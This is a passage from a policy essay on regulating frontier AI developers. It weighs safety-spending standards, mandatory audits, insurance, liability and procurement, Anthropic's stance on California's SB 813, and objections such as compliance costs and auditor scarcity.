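The agency and the provider share a gain of 120 − k − 2,500/k, where 120 is what the model would save if it were perfectly safe, k is the amount spent on safety training, and 2,500/k is the expected cost of the remaining accidents. The gain is largest when k is 50, which leaves 20 to share.

A legal minimum of 40 on safety spending changes nothing, because the agency already spends 50. A minimum of 60 raises its spending by a fifth and reduces the gain only slightly, to about 18. A minimum of 100 turns the gain into a loss of 5, so the agency stops using the model. Large fines can also make it stop. If they doubled the cost of accidents, the agency would want to spend about 71 on safety, but that spending and remaining accidents would together cost about 141, more than the model saves.

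Tsoy finds a similar danger when the rule applies to the provider. A moderate standard can benefit the whole industry, because without one the provider often does too little safety work, but a strict standard can drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies for safety work avoid this problem, but the government has to fund them.

These results assume perfect enforcement, with fines large enough to make everyone comply. California, by contrast, caps fines at $1 million. The results also exclude catastrophic risks. If a model might cause a catastrophe, a regulator might want it to leave the market.

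However, a provider that leaves the market can keep using its model. A strict standard that applied only to sales could encourage a developer to stop selling its most dangerous model and use it for research instead. The developer would then escape both the standard and its customers' scrutiny. A strict standard therefore needs to apply to internal use too.

### Other objections to mandates

Compliance costs can keep new companies out. On Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a level 1 audit would add less than 0.5 per cent to the cost of the $139 million training run in the earlier example, and a $1 million level 2 audit would add about 0.7 per cent, so a company that can afford the run could also pay for either audit. But the fee doesn't cover staff time, delays or the cost of fixing any problems the auditor finds. Brundage and colleagues accept that some small start-ups might drop a product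 to avoid an audit, which is a reason to exempt companies well behind the frontier.

Large companies might welcome this burden on their rivals. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes how Anthropic's position has hardened. In 2024 the company expected the law to require outside testing eventually but wanted to develop it gradually. In June 2026 Amodei called for a requirement that qualified outsiders test all models above a compute threshold, and for power to block or reverse the release of models that fail.

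Anthropic could gain from such a rule because it would hold back smaller competitors, or because it would let Anthropic be careful without falling behind. Its support for the rule is consistent with both motives, so the details of its proposal are more informative. Evaluators would not be allowed a financial interest in the developer, would see its unredacted risk report and could publish their criticisms. Those terms would be uncomfortable for Anthropic too. Not all large companies want audits, and the Business Software Alliance opposed even California's voluntary scheme.

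Ball's objection to a central regulator is partly practical. He doubts that traditional regulation can adapt quickly enough, and AI companies understand their systems better than officials do. But governments can develop some expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute reports having more than 100 technical staff. As an intermediate solution, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could pay more than the government does, inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation, while the government would approve its standards.

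Skilled auditors are scarce as well. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people outside the companies work full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI. If a law required more audits than they could do well, it would encourage bad ones. A mandate could start with the few most advanced companies and expand as more auditors qualify.

Those auditors may also be using the wrong methods. The Business Software Alliance argues that official approval could favour particular tests before anyone knows which are best, and that California should follow international standards instead. It also complains that SB 813 sets no minimum experience for auditors. These are reasonable criticisms, though waiting would also slow auditors' learning, since they learn partly by doing audits. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit stable and let the methods change. SB 813 requires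 the state to review its criteria regularly, which should help if the agency does it often enough.

Finally, companies might move somewhere with weaker rules. Moving does not help a seller much if a rule applies to everything sold in a market, as the EU's AI Act does, because the company could escape the rule only by giving up its customers there. A developer with no customers can leave more easily, and SSI already has offices in California and Tel Aviv. Such a developer would still need advanced chips, so governments could attach conditions to their sale or export.

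The table applies the four instruments to three kinds of developer. The unprofitable seller has customers but depends on its investors' money.

| Instrument | Profitable seller | Unprofitable seller | Developer with no outside users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory audit | Customers, insurers and regulators can all act on the findings, if the auditor is independent | Much the same, but the developer may resist the delay more strongly | Works only if the duty depends on training or spending and covers internal models; a regulator must be able to act on the findings |
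| Insurance | Rewards safety if the insurer can measure it | Compulsory cover creates a cost now, before profits arrive | Little reason to buy it voluntarily; compulsory cover could work, but insurers would have very little data |
| Liability | Useful up to the value of the company, if victims can trace the harm | Weakens as the company spends its investors' money | Applies without customers, but harm may be hard to trace; protection from misuse claims offers it nothing |
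| Procurement | Limited if government sales are a small part of revenue | Potentially strong, because the developer needs the income | None |
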